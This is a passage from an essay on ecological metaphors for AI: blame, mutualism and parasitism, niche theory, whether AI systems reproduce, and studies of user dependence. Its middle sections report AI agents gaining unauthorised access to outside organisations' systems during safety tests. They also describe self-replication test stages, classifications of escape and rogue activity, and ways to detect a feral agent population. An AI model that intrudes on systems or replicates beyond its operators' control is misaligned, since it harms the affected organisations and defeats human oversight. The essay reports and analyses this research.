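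One juror initially assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the system, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. If the company had taken on the system's share, its own would have risen to 55 percent. Instead, the juror lowered it to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share from the compensation, a victim who lost $100,000 would then recover $75,000 instead of $90,000.

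Such an extreme shift was unusual. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system, jurors moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. But many of these jurors had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Jurors moved more blame to the victim or user than scaling would explain in only 26 judgements, or 27 percent of those the researchers could check. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the system, so how people picture AI may matter less than the critics suppose.

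Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people judge an AI system's developer to be highly causal when the story mentions one. In the basic scenario, a user told an AI system to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the system's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the system 62. Including the developer in the story reduced the user's rating but not the system's.

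Together, these results suggest that people may hold a company less responsible when an account leaves it out, whatever vocabulary the account uses. Ecological wording would be easy to test directly. Half of the jurors could read that a system "spread into" a hospital and the other half that a company sold it to the hospital, with all other facts the same.

### What the plain version leaves out

Replacing the ecological sentence with a list of decisions can also obscure the pattern those decisions produce. Suppose 200 hospitals each try several models and keep the one whose letters draw the fewest complaints. After a few years, the models still in use may all leave out bad news. No manager chose that result, and a list of 200 purchases wouldn't show it. "Managers selected for letters that omit bad news, without meaning to" names the people and explains the pattern.

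AI agents also complicate the plain version. Nguyen and colleagues mention that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. "The company broke in" would wrongly suggest that the company chose the targets, while "the agent broke in" omits whoever was running it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems themselves now hold some decision-making power, and that we can recognise this without treating them as legal persons or moral agents.

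The problem critics raise also arises when biologists describe real organisms. In *The war of the roses* (2005), the ecologist Brendon Larson discusses tamarisk, a shrub that has taken over riverbanks in the American southwest. He cites the argument that it spread because people had altered the flow of the rivers in ways that suited it. Calling the shrub an invader draws attention away from what people did to the rivers. Larson suggested another ecological term for such species, "human symbionts", in the old sense of organisms that live together, because it would remind people of their own part in the spread.

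An ecological description can therefore include human actors, as *From "Tool" to "Niche Partner"* does by naming companies and states. But the writer has to add the companies deliberately, because the word "niche" doesn't imply them.

### Fitness without welfare

Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens, far more than the population of any wild bird species. If we count only survival and reproduction, chickens and people are mutualists, because each species feeds the other and helps it multiply. But farmers slaughter most meat chickens within a few weeks of hatching, and many grow so fast that they have trouble walking.

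In ecology, "mutualism" means that both sides gain fitness, which is different from being good for both in the moral sense. Suppose AI companions make millions of people happier, but those people have fewer children as a result. An ecologist who measured fitness would record a loss for people, and if the companions gained copies, the relation would count as parasitism. The ecologist would record a gain for people if AI systems made food and medicine so cheap that families grew, even if the same systems managed the parents' jobs in a way that made them miserable.

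The number of copies of an AI system likewise measures how far it has spread, not whether spreading is good for it. If AI systems have no interests, being copied a million times doesn't benefit them, however much the company earns from it. If they do have interests, a million copies could mean a million bad lives, as it does for chickens.

### From description to judgement

The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals tend to move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. If researchers established that people and AI systems form a stable mutualism, they would still need a further premise to conclude that the arrangement is acceptable, such as "any relation that sustains both sides is acceptable". Chicken farming sustains both farmers and chickens, so anyone who objects to how farmers treat chickens already rejects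 that premise.

Some words make it easy to miss a shift from description to evaluation. Luccioni and LaCroix describe "AI" as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, because calling a product AI also suggests that it is advanced. In everyday speech, "parasite" and "mutualism" are thick concepts too, though biologists use them only to describe. Readers may therefore approve of a relation when a writer has shown only that it meets the biological definition of mutualism.

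A stable coexistence can be unjust to people. Medieval lords and serfs coexisted for centuries because the lords needed labour and the serfs needed land and protection. The arrangement also lasted partly because the law stopped serfs from leaving, so its stability doesn't excuse the injustice. AI systems might one day run the farms and power stations for a few owners, while everyone else received enough to live on but had no say in how the systems worked. The human population could still hold steady for generations. To judge the arrangement, we would have to ask whether people had agreed to it, whether they could leave, and how the gains were shared. Ecologists don't need to ask these questions to classify a relation, and the plus sign they use to mark a benefit to a whole species can hide large losses for some of its members.

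The relationship could also be unjust to AI systems, if they have interests and their work frustrates those interests. We can't learn whether they have interests from the ecological classification, since a plant can be a mutualist without feeling anything. Asking the systems wouldn't settle it either, because developers train them in how to talk about themselves.

Defenders can reply that biologists already keep fitness and welfare apart, so the fault lies with people who borrow their terms carelessly. They can also say that anyone judging these relations needs facts. The number of chickens depends on farmers' profits, which explains why the chickens' lives don't improve simply because people want more of them. Improving their lives requires a change in the law or in what buyers will pay for. If the number of copies of a chatbot depends on revenue, its users' welfare will affect its spread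 only where it affects revenue, and a regulator who knows this can intervene in the right place.

In *The socio-ecological niche*, McInturff, Alagona and colleagues (2025) propose a version of the niche that includes human influence on other species' roles, and they see it as a link between ecology and justice. They draw their version's additional insights from the social sciences and humanities, which supports the critics' point that the ecological concept doesn't supply them.

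### How "parasite" became a political insult

The word "parasite" referred to people before it referred to parasitic animals such as tapeworms. In *Metaphorical parasites and "parasitic" metaphors* (2014), the linguist Andreas Musolff traces it to a Greek word for someone who eats at another's table. The Greek word may first have meant priests who ate together. By the sixteenth century, English writers used "parasite" for flatterers who lived off the rich, and audiences mostly laughed at such characters.

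In the eighteenth century, the word "parasite" came to cover organisms that feed on others. Political writers soon applied it to people again, now with the implication that a parasite may kill its host and should therefore be removed. French revolutionaries attacked aristocratic privilege in these terms. The Soviet Union gave "social parasite" a legal definition and imprisoned or expelled the people it covered. From the late eighteenth century, writers also applied the word to Jews, and the Nazis used it to justify genocide.

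"Invasive" has a milder history, but it too has moved between ecology and politics in both directions. Larson worries that the military language of invasion biology sounds xenophobic to many people. He quotes a San Francisco politician who played down the problem of invasive species by asking how many of the city's residents were themselves "invasive exotics". Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* (2025) describes research on how nationalist newspapers in Britain used stories about invasive species against immigrants before the Brexit vote. It also reports a 2025 dispute in which one group of scientists called the parallels between biological invasions and human migration potentially fruitful, while another called the comparison scientifically flawed and open to political misuse. The word can do harm even without comparing anyone to an animal. The Contrarian's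 *How metaphors catalyze and crystallize anti-immigrant sentiment and policy* (2025) argues that it makes force seem legitimate by portraying migrants as an enemy army.

### Machines, and the people attached to them

Calling a phone a parasite poses a greater risk to people than to the phone, which has no feelings to hurt. People often control parasites by acting on their hosts, for instance by quarantining patients or killing infected cattle. If we describe someone who posts messages from a spiral persona as infected, we start to see that person as a source of danger and their reasons as symptoms. Forum members may then mock or ban them, leaving them with only the chatbot to talk to. Other people may hide how much they use chatbots. These are guesses, as nobody seems to have studied whether the word has such effects on AI users.

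Larson describes a California state agency's announcement in 1997 that it would poison a reservoir to kill invasive pike. Residents of the nearby town of Portola, who got fish and water from the reservoir, felt that the agency was making war on them rather than on the fish. People who had talked to a "parasitic" persona every day for a year might react similarly if a company deleted it overnight.

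However, a word's history doesn't make a claim false. A tapeworm is still a parasite, and the Nazis' use of that word doesn't refute the claim that an app harms its users for its owner's gain. In a 2003 paper discussed in Undark, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff argued that people who want to control invasive species should be believed when they say they are trying to prevent environmental damage. The ecologist Mark Davis wants biologists to judge species by their impact rather than their origin, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Applying Davis's standard to AI would mean objecting to the harm a system does, not to its being new or strange.

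Musolff thinks "parasite" might still be useful for analysing how metaphors spread if people could use it without its insulting overtones. He is more sceptical of calling racist ideas a "mind virus". He points out that all ideas, useful or harmful, need brains to reproduce them, so the label explains very little. The same objection applies to calling a text pattern a parasite just because people and models copy it. Douglas's account avoids this objection only because he also predicts how the harm will vary with the route by which a pattern spreads.

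It seems reasonable to call products and texts "parasitic" only when they have been shown to cause harm, and to avoid calling their users "hosts" or "infected". "Misled" or "harmed" is usually enough, and either word allows that the person may have had sensible reasons for what they did.

### Does ecology need the niche?

People who borrow a scientific term usually want some of its authority too, but the authority of "niche" is disputed. Musters and de Snoo argue that ecologists urgently need accurate predictions to stop the loss of species, and that the niche concept doesn't provide them. In their account, organisms constantly make decisions using information from their genes, bodily state, past experience and surroundings. Each decision changes the situation for other organisms, so communities keep changing. They think the niche belongs to an older picture of nature in which every species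 has a fixed place. They also think competition, which was central to niche theory, matters less than ecologists once believed, because cooperation between species is so common.

Musters and de Snoo would simulate individual organisms instead. Grinnell looked for the temperatures and kind of cover that the California thrasher requires. A modeller taking their approach might simulate thousands of thrashers, each deciding where to feed based on the hawks and bushes it had seen, and check whether the simulated birds ended up where real thrashers live. The modeller would also have to rule out that chance and physical conditions alone produce the same pattern. Machine learning might help sort organisms into groups that are useful for prediction, and these groups need not be species.

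Few people have tested such simulations against independent data, because there is little data on what organisms perceive and how they then act. It is therefore unclear whether the proposed replacement predicts better than the niche does, as Musters and de Snoo largely acknowledge. Their main criticism is of fixed niches, but a species can have limits of the kind Hutchinson described even if its surroundings change every day.

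Musters and de Snoo are in a minority. According to *The Ecological Niche*, the accepted view is that ecologists can't do without the niche concept, partly because it is central to the principle of competitive exclusion. Biologists are also still finding new uses for it. In *On the Epistemic Roles of the Individualized Niche Concept*, Kaiser and Morrow identify four fruitful roles for the idea that an individual animal has its own niche.

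A more important problem for writers on AI is that "niche" has two technical senses. Trappes (2021), in *Defining the niche for niche construction*, shows that niche construction theorists define a niche as the sum of the selection pressures on a population, which is not what ecologists usually mean. "AI is changing the human niche" and "the chatbot has found a niche" use these different senses. The first sentence is about what now helps or hinders people, and the second is about what keeps a product going. An argument that moves from one to the other may change its subject without anyone noticing.

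The alternative that Musters and de Snoo recommend could work quite well for AI. To predict which schools will use an AI tutor, researchers could simulate 1,000 schools that each choose according to price, test results and what neighbouring schools say. Head teachers and companies would make the decisions in this model, as the first group of critics also wanted.

### Predictions, tools and employees

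Defenders of ecological terms have a good general answer to all of these objections: a term is worth using when it leads to a checkable prediction that people might not otherwise have made. As Hesse's test implies, whether a term does this depends on the open points of the analogy rather than on how apt the analogy sounds.

Maria Farrell wants to abolish the term "tech ecosystem", but she herself compares rage and disinformation on social media to the algae that choke a river when fertiliser runs into it from farms. Skimming off the algae does little good while the fertiliser keeps flowing. If the comparison holds, deleting individual posts should have only a brief effect on a platform that still rewards engagement, while reducing the reward should have a lasting one. Researchers could test this by comparing the two measures in different countries. An economist could predict the same result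 from incentives alone, but the ecology also suggests a delay. Lakes can stay choked for years after farmers stop the run-off, because the lake mud still holds the nutrients. A platform's users might likewise keep their habits long after the rewards have gone.

The defenders also answer that every familiar picture of AI carries assumptions. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors that the public uses for AI, including an assistant, a computer, an animal, a knowledgeable friend, a fairy godmother and a wolf in sheep's clothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that metaphors influence which policies people prefer. "Tool" suggests that the user is in control and so responsible for the result, which fits a spell-checker better than an agent that works alone overnight.

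Calling an AI system an "employee" or a "product" directs responsibility towards the company, but on different legal grounds. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an employer is normally liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, and the resulting 64 percent exceeded the state's 60 percent threshold for making the employer liable for all the damages. If an AI system is a product, a company may be liable even if it was not careless, as under the European Union's rules for AI products released from 9 December 2026.

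Other ways of describing AI also mislead, which is a reason to compare them but doesn't justify any particular ecological term. Which description is most useful depends on the question. A judge deciding who pays for a deleted database can get an answer by treating the AI as an "employee" or a "product", but not as a "mutualist". Employment law is little help in predicting which of 50 assistants will still be in use in five years, but asking what customers and companies are selecting for may help.

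## What reproduces, and who controls it?

Boudry, Douglas and Rainey can disagree about whether AI is evolving without disagreeing about any fact, because each has a different "organism" in mind. When Boudry calls today's AI fully domesticated, he means the models that companies build and release. Douglas's parasite is a pattern of text, and Rainey's new individual might be a family with an inherited AI, or a firm. It therefore helps to check each candidate separately against Lewontin's conditions.

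"Control" needs care too, because it can mean choosing which individuals reproduce or being able to stop them reproducing at all. A dog breeder can do both. Thousands of gardeners choose which tomatoes to save seed from, but none of them could stop everyone else growing tomatoes.

| Candidate | What varies | What passes to a copy, and how faithfully | What decides success | Do people control the copying? |
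| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Nothing, among copies of one file | The whole file, exactly | Whether someone keeps, runs or downloads it | Yes. The developer can stop it only if the weights are secret |
| Family of fine-tuned models | Training, task, language, licence | The parent's weights, which developers then change on purpose | Whether developers choose it as a starting point | Yes, but many people choose and nobody can stop them all |
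| Running agent | Instructions, memory, tools | Software and perhaps notes, exactly if the copying works | The operator's decision, or the agent's ability to find computers and stay on them | Yes, outside a few experiments |
| Persona | Name, manner, stated aims | A description or old conversations, loosely | Whether users come back and models will play the part | Partly. Users copy it and companies can block it |
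| Text pattern | Wording and themes | The text, exactly if pasted and loosely if retold | Whether people and models repeat it | Partly. People do much of the copying, but nobody directs it |
| Product | Features, price, underlying model | Design ideas, loosely | Sales and the company's plans | Yes |
| Firm | Routines, staff, software | Manuals and habits, loosely, and only when a firm opens a branch or someone imitates it | Profit and the owner's wish to expand | Yes |

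Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are copied more faithfully than any gene, so they don't evolve on their own. If a company runs 10,000 copies of one file, the copies have no heritable differences for selection to act on. The company may retrain the model next year, but Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes this kind of change as "persistence without descent". Heritable differences can arise, however, when outsiders can download the weights and alter them.

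### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to use and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of 1.86 million models there and links each one to the model it came from, where its developer had named one. IBM's Granite 3.1 model, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from it. Most of these were compressed versions for cheaper hardware, and only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Some other models have lines of descent that run to nearly 40 generations.

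The researchers treated the short record that Hugging Face keeps for each model, rather than the model's weights, as its DNA. This record lists details such as the model's licence, task and languages. For each pair of models, they counted the terms in each record, with rare terms counted more heavily, and calculated how closely the counts matched. They sampled pairs of parents and children, siblings and more distant relatives, using only fine-tuned models (ones that developers had trained further) with a single parent.

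Relatives resembled each other much more than random pairs did, so some traits are inherited. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, and random mutation would have the opposite effect. Suppose each child has a 10 percent chance of randomly changing each item in its parent's record. A child will match its parent on 90 percent of items, but two siblings will match each other on only about 81 percent, because either may have changed. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, they must have changed in the same direction.

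Many of the changes from parent to child tended to go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues could compare the licences of parent and child in 320,065 cases. The licence changed in about 15 percent of them, usually to a more permissive one. The stated task changed in 23 percent of cases. Models that listed many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English. The documents describing the models also became about half as long from parent to child, and about 30 percent of derived models had documents labelled as automatically generated.

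The researchers attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits. That may be right, but the trends don't show selection. If every model started with a restrictive licence, and 15 percent of children switched to a permissive one in each generation with none switching back, 56 percent would have permissive licences after five generations, even if every model had the same number of children. To detect selection, researchers would have to compare siblings with different licences and see which ones other developers build on more often. The shared direction could also come partly from fine-tuning software that fills in the same items for every user.

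A further weakness is that the records are more like labels than genes, since a developer can change the licence without changing the model. However, there is some evidence that models inherit more than labels. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) argues that a model's lineage helps to predict its performance. One of its data sets covers 143 models in the family of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-7B. Some of them have several parents because developers can average the weights of two or more models, which cannot be done with adult animals.

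A model's success can be measured by its downloads or by its children, the models made by modifying it. In the Hugging Face data, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev has the most children. A biologist would count children, because a model that millions of people use but nobody modifies has no descendants to inherit its traits.

The findings on licences reveal the most about control. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on Google's terms too. When a descendant of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often one with no such requirement. Google therefore doesn't fully control what happens to Gemma's descendants, but other people still choose which ones to make. In the same way, a crop is still domesticated when a farmer replants saved seed in breach of the seed company's contract.

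### Can a running agent copy itself?

Copying an agent requires both copying a file and having somewhere to run it. *SOCK* (2025), a set of tests for language models, defines self-replication as making a separate, running copy that works as well as the original. It adds that the copy should keep working in different computing environments, which the models it tested had serious trouble achieving. This requirement resembles survival in ecology, where a seedling that dies the day after it sprouts does not help continue its parent's line.

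The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its test suite, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources such as computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. On 11 of these families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

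These tasks simplify what an agent would have to do outside a test, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without instructions, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

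An average score can also overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole sequence. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of two early stages and 30 percent at each of two later ones. Its average is 60 percent, but it will complete all four stages only about 7 percent of the time. Even that low rate can be enough for growth if the agent can make many attempts. With 20 attempts before anyone stopped it, the agent would leave about 1.5 copies on average, and if those copies did equally well, their number would grow.

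In October 2026, Anthropic published newer tests of whether small models could spread between cheap internet-connected devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that Anthropic says no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, but expects small models to be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

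That forecast applies a trend seen in simplified tests to real devices, and outside experts differ on how seriously to take it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the work had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems, and ordinary computer worms have been copying themselves since the 1980s.

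In an Anthropic experiment, when a small model passed notes from one generation of copies to the next, its success at setting itself up on a device rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. This result matters more for evolution than for security because the notes let copies inherit what earlier copies had learned, which copying the weights exactly can't do. If such agents ever evolved, the notes might change much faster than the model. But the experiment doesn't show selection, which would require copies with better notes to make more copies of themselves than others do.

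### Escaping is not breeding

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during safety tests in 2026. In the biological sense, feral dogs are those whose ancestors bred outside human control, so a dog that jumps the fence and kills a neighbour's chickens is badly controlled but not feral. Whether the AI agents in these incidents could be called feral in this sense depends on whether they left copies that made further copies, and whether some inherited variants did better than others.

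No evidence has come to light of AI systems reproducing outside human control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classifies breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment as having already happened, and full escape as hypothetical. Even an agent that fully escaped would not have reproduced if it made no copies of itself.

Crime is another case where an AI agent can act without permission but still be under human control. Criminals have built an agent that takes over other people's exposed AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The systems' owners never agreed to this, but the criminals designed the agent and it serves their purposes. A closer biological comparison would be a stolen herd of cattle, which has a new keeper but is still domesticated.

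The incidents are still relevant to whether agents could become feral, because getting into other people's computers is one of the skills a feral agent would need. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 study's argument that the danger depends far more on an agent's autonomy, persistence, aims and access to tools than on whether it can copy itself.

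### Who decided that GPT-4o should go?

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 but gave in to users' protests within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026 and did not give in that time.

Many of the people who objected felt attached to the model. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when GPT-4o went offline. More than 33 percent described it as more than a tool and 22 percent as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion*. Before the second withdrawal, campaigners accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" in the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). People who signed *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*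 argued that the choice of model should belong to users.

OpenAI justified the withdrawal by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If ChatGPT has 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez gives, that would be about 190,000 people. But low use was partly OpenAI's own doing, because it had made GPT-5 the default and moved GPT-4o to a setting for older models, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes. Only paying subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o.

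Still, one of GPT-4o's traits affected how long it lasted. OpenAI (2026) says it brought the model back partly because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth. This looks a little like selection, with users as part of the environment, but there was no population of copies that differed in warmth and passed the difference on. Instead, OpenAI designed the warmth into later models. It says that users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

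The campaigners could persuade OpenAI but couldn't overrule it, because only the company held the weights. If OpenAI had published them, anyone with enough computing power could have kept GPT-4o running, and the company couldn't have withdrawn those copies or repaired their faults. People would still have controlled the model's copying, and it would have survived for as long as volunteers were willing to pay to run it.

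What ended in February also depends on which unit we consider. GPT-4o's weights remained in service because outside developers could still use the model in their own software, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The product, ChatGPT, continued with a newer model. But for someone who had talked to a particular persona every evening, the companion may have been gone, or may have survived only as a file of old conversations that they could try giving to another chatbot.

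### A tame model carrying a wild text

A model can be domesticated while a text that passes through it is not, just as a farmer decides which cows breed but not which strain of a virus they give each other. OpenAI decided how to train GPT-4o, when to release it and when to withdraw it. Nobody had the same control over the seeds and manifestos that users produced with it. Users chose whether to post them, but no one chose which wording would spread from forum to forum, and a moderator who deleted one copy left the others in place.

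The text still needs people, but it would be domesticated only if someone selected its variants, and nobody seems to do that for these texts. House mice likewise live in buildings that people heat and eat food that people store, but nobody breeds them. Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario can therefore apply to the model in a conversation while their ecosystem scenario applies to the text in the same conversation.

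Text patterns could also evolve faster than models. As Douglas points out in *Persona Parasitology*, a pattern that users post every day gets feedback much sooner than one that depends on companies training a new model. A seed might go through dozens of versions while the model stays the same. Copying by hand is also likely to introduce variation, because people shorten, expand and combine texts, whereas a company that copies weights tries to avoid any change.

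It is unclear whether these texts evolve, since many spiral personas may have had no parent text. To find out, researchers could collect dated versions of a popular seed, work out which version came from which, and check whether some changes led to more copies in several communities that had little contact with each other. A change that caught on in only one community might have spread by luck, perhaps because a popular user posted it.

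Products and firms are weaker candidates for wild reproduction, because firms copy each other's features on purpose and rarely produce new firms that resemble them. Competition may push managers into choices they dislike, as Hendrycks fears, but managers still control the copying in the sense that matters for domestication.

### What a feral population would look like

To show that AI agents were reproducing outside human control, investigators would first need to find running copies that no person had started or was maintaining. They would then need to show that these copies had made others over several generations and that the resulting population met Lewontin's conditions. Finally, they would need to show that the population persisted despite attempts to remove it and without an operator choosing which copies survived.

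Biologists trace outbreaks by comparing the genomes of viruses from different patients. Investigators could similarly collect agents' notes, instructions and weights from affected computers each week and reconstruct the agents' family tree. If a line in the notes that helps an agent avoid removal appears in 5 percent of copies in January and 80 percent in June, and the same happens in several networks with no contact between them, luck is an unlikely explanation, since chance should make different lines common in different networks.

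A hidden operator could produce the same rise by sending all the agents better instructions. The tree would help to tell the two apart, because an operator's update should appear in many unrelated branches at about the same time, while an inherited change should appear first in one copy and then only in its descendants. This test would be less reliable if the agents shared notes, as bacteria share genes, because a useful line could then spread between branches without human help. Investigators would also have to look for the operator, for example by checking whether the copies still received messages from a common source and whether they kept changing after someone cut off that source.

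## Are people better or worse off?

Mutualism differs from parasitism in how the AI system affects the people who use it, and we can't learn that from how the system spreads. One obvious test is to take the AI away and see whether its users do worse.

Ecologists also run removal tests, for example by keeping ants off plants to find out whether treehoppers benefited from the ants' protection. But these tests can be misleading if one partner has changed because of the other.

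### Gain and dependence

*Asobara tabida*, a small wasp whose young grow inside fruit-fly larvae, carries bacteria called *Wolbachia* in its cells. When researchers killed the bacteria with antibiotics, the female wasps stopped producing eggs. Closely related wasps lay eggs without *Wolbachia*, so the bacteria may have given *A. tabida* little except a need for them, even though the experiment alone suggests a large benefit.

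de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005), in *Understanding mutualism when there is adaptation to the partner*, distinguish two ways of measuring what a species gains. Its proximate response is the short-term effect of adding or removing the partner, with no time for adaptation. Its ultimate response allows for adaptation, so the fair comparison is with a species that has evolved to live alone. The wasp clearly benefits by the first measure and may not benefit at all by the second.

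To separate gain from dependence, ecologists need to compare hosts that have the partner, hosts that have lost it and hosts that never had it. The gain is how much better hosts with the partner do than hosts that never had it. The dependence is how much worse hosts that have lost the partner do than hosts that never had it. If the hosts that have lost it do better instead, the partner has left a lasting benefit.

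People don't become dependent on AI by adaptation in the biological sense. Someone who stops doing sums in their head gets worse at it through lack of practice and can improve again by practising, whereas the wasp can't regain the ability to make eggs. A study of people should therefore record how long ago they lost access to the AI. People also choose whether to use AI, so users may have differed from non-users before they started. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use AI or go without it.

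### An invented example

In a hypothetical study, people score 70 on a task with AI and 42 after losing access to it, while similar people who never used it score 50. These results could support different ecological labels.

| Comparison | Difference | Label it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With AI against never had it | 70 − 50 = 20 | Mutualism |
| AI withdrawn against never had it | 42 − 50 = −8 | Parasitism |
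| With AI against AI withdrawn | 70 − 42 = 28 | A stronger mutualism |

The last row overstates the benefit because only 20 of its 28 points are a gain from using the AI. The other 8 are harm caused by dependence on it, which a researcher who only withdrew the AI would count as part of the benefit.

Whether users are better off depends on how often they have to work without AI. If *x* is the share of tasks they do with AI, their average score is 70*x* + 42(1 − *x*), which exceeds 50 when *x* is more than 2/7, or about 29 percent. An office worker whose AI fails one day a month scores well above 50, but a student who has to sit every exam without AI scores 8 points below. The calculation treats all tasks as equally important, which would be wrong for a pilot who needs to fly by hand only in emergencies.

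Removing a harmful product can make it look valuable. If users scored 48 with AI and 30 after losing it, their scores would fall by 18 points. The AI would seem to have helped them, even if they would have scored above 48 had they never used it. Distress at losing a product is ambiguous for the same reason. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the protests showed that many users wanted it back, but not whether they were happier than if they had never used it.

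### Learning mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with about 1,000 students in a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, another used a tutoring version, and a third had no AI. All the students later took a test without AI.

According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, then scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with a tutoring version, which gave hints without directly giving the answer, solved 127 percent more, and Bastani and colleagues found that its safeguards essentially eliminated the harm on the test.

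If we set the score of the students without AI at 100 both times, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 148 in practice and 83 on the test, while users of the tutoring version scored 227 and about 100. We can't combine these figures as in the invented example, because the practice problems and the test were different tasks. We would also need to know how students did on the test with a chatbot. A school that wants students to be able to do mathematics on their own can ignore the practice scores, because the tutoring version more than doubled them without teaching students noticeably more than ordinary practice did.

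Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who had used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A survey asking users whether a chatbot had helped them could therefore show a benefit where a test would show a loss.

In another experiment, people kept what they had gained. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help, across four areas of mathematics. The learning gain was 17 percent with ChatGPT's help and 1.85 percent with none. The gain was slightly larger with ChatGPT's help than with the tutors', though the difference could have been due to chance. The 274 participants were spread over 12 combinations of help and topic, so each combination had only about 23 people.

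Here, people who had received help from AI did better afterwards than those who had not, so the help had a lasting benefit instead of leaving them dependent on it. This may be because ChatGPT had written explanations for people to study, while the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could ask it to do the work. But the two experiments also had different participants and tests, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

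*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of mentoring for disadvantaged students, had similar findings. Its AI mentor was not allowed to give answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. The researchers concluded that an AI with these limits can help students manage their own learning instead of doing it for them, although they want longer follow-up.

AI may harm someone other than the person using it. FutureEd describes an experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a June 2026 draft study that had not yet been peer reviewed. Students scored lower on standardised final exams when their teachers used AI, and the damage was greatest among students whose teachers were already weaker. Lead author Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial, thinks teachers were delegating work they should have done themselves. A teacher who saved two hours a week might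 still gain. Calling this a mutualism between teachers and AI would be accurate but would leave out the harm to students.

### Doctors on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for and remove adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

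*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared about three months before its introduction with about three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

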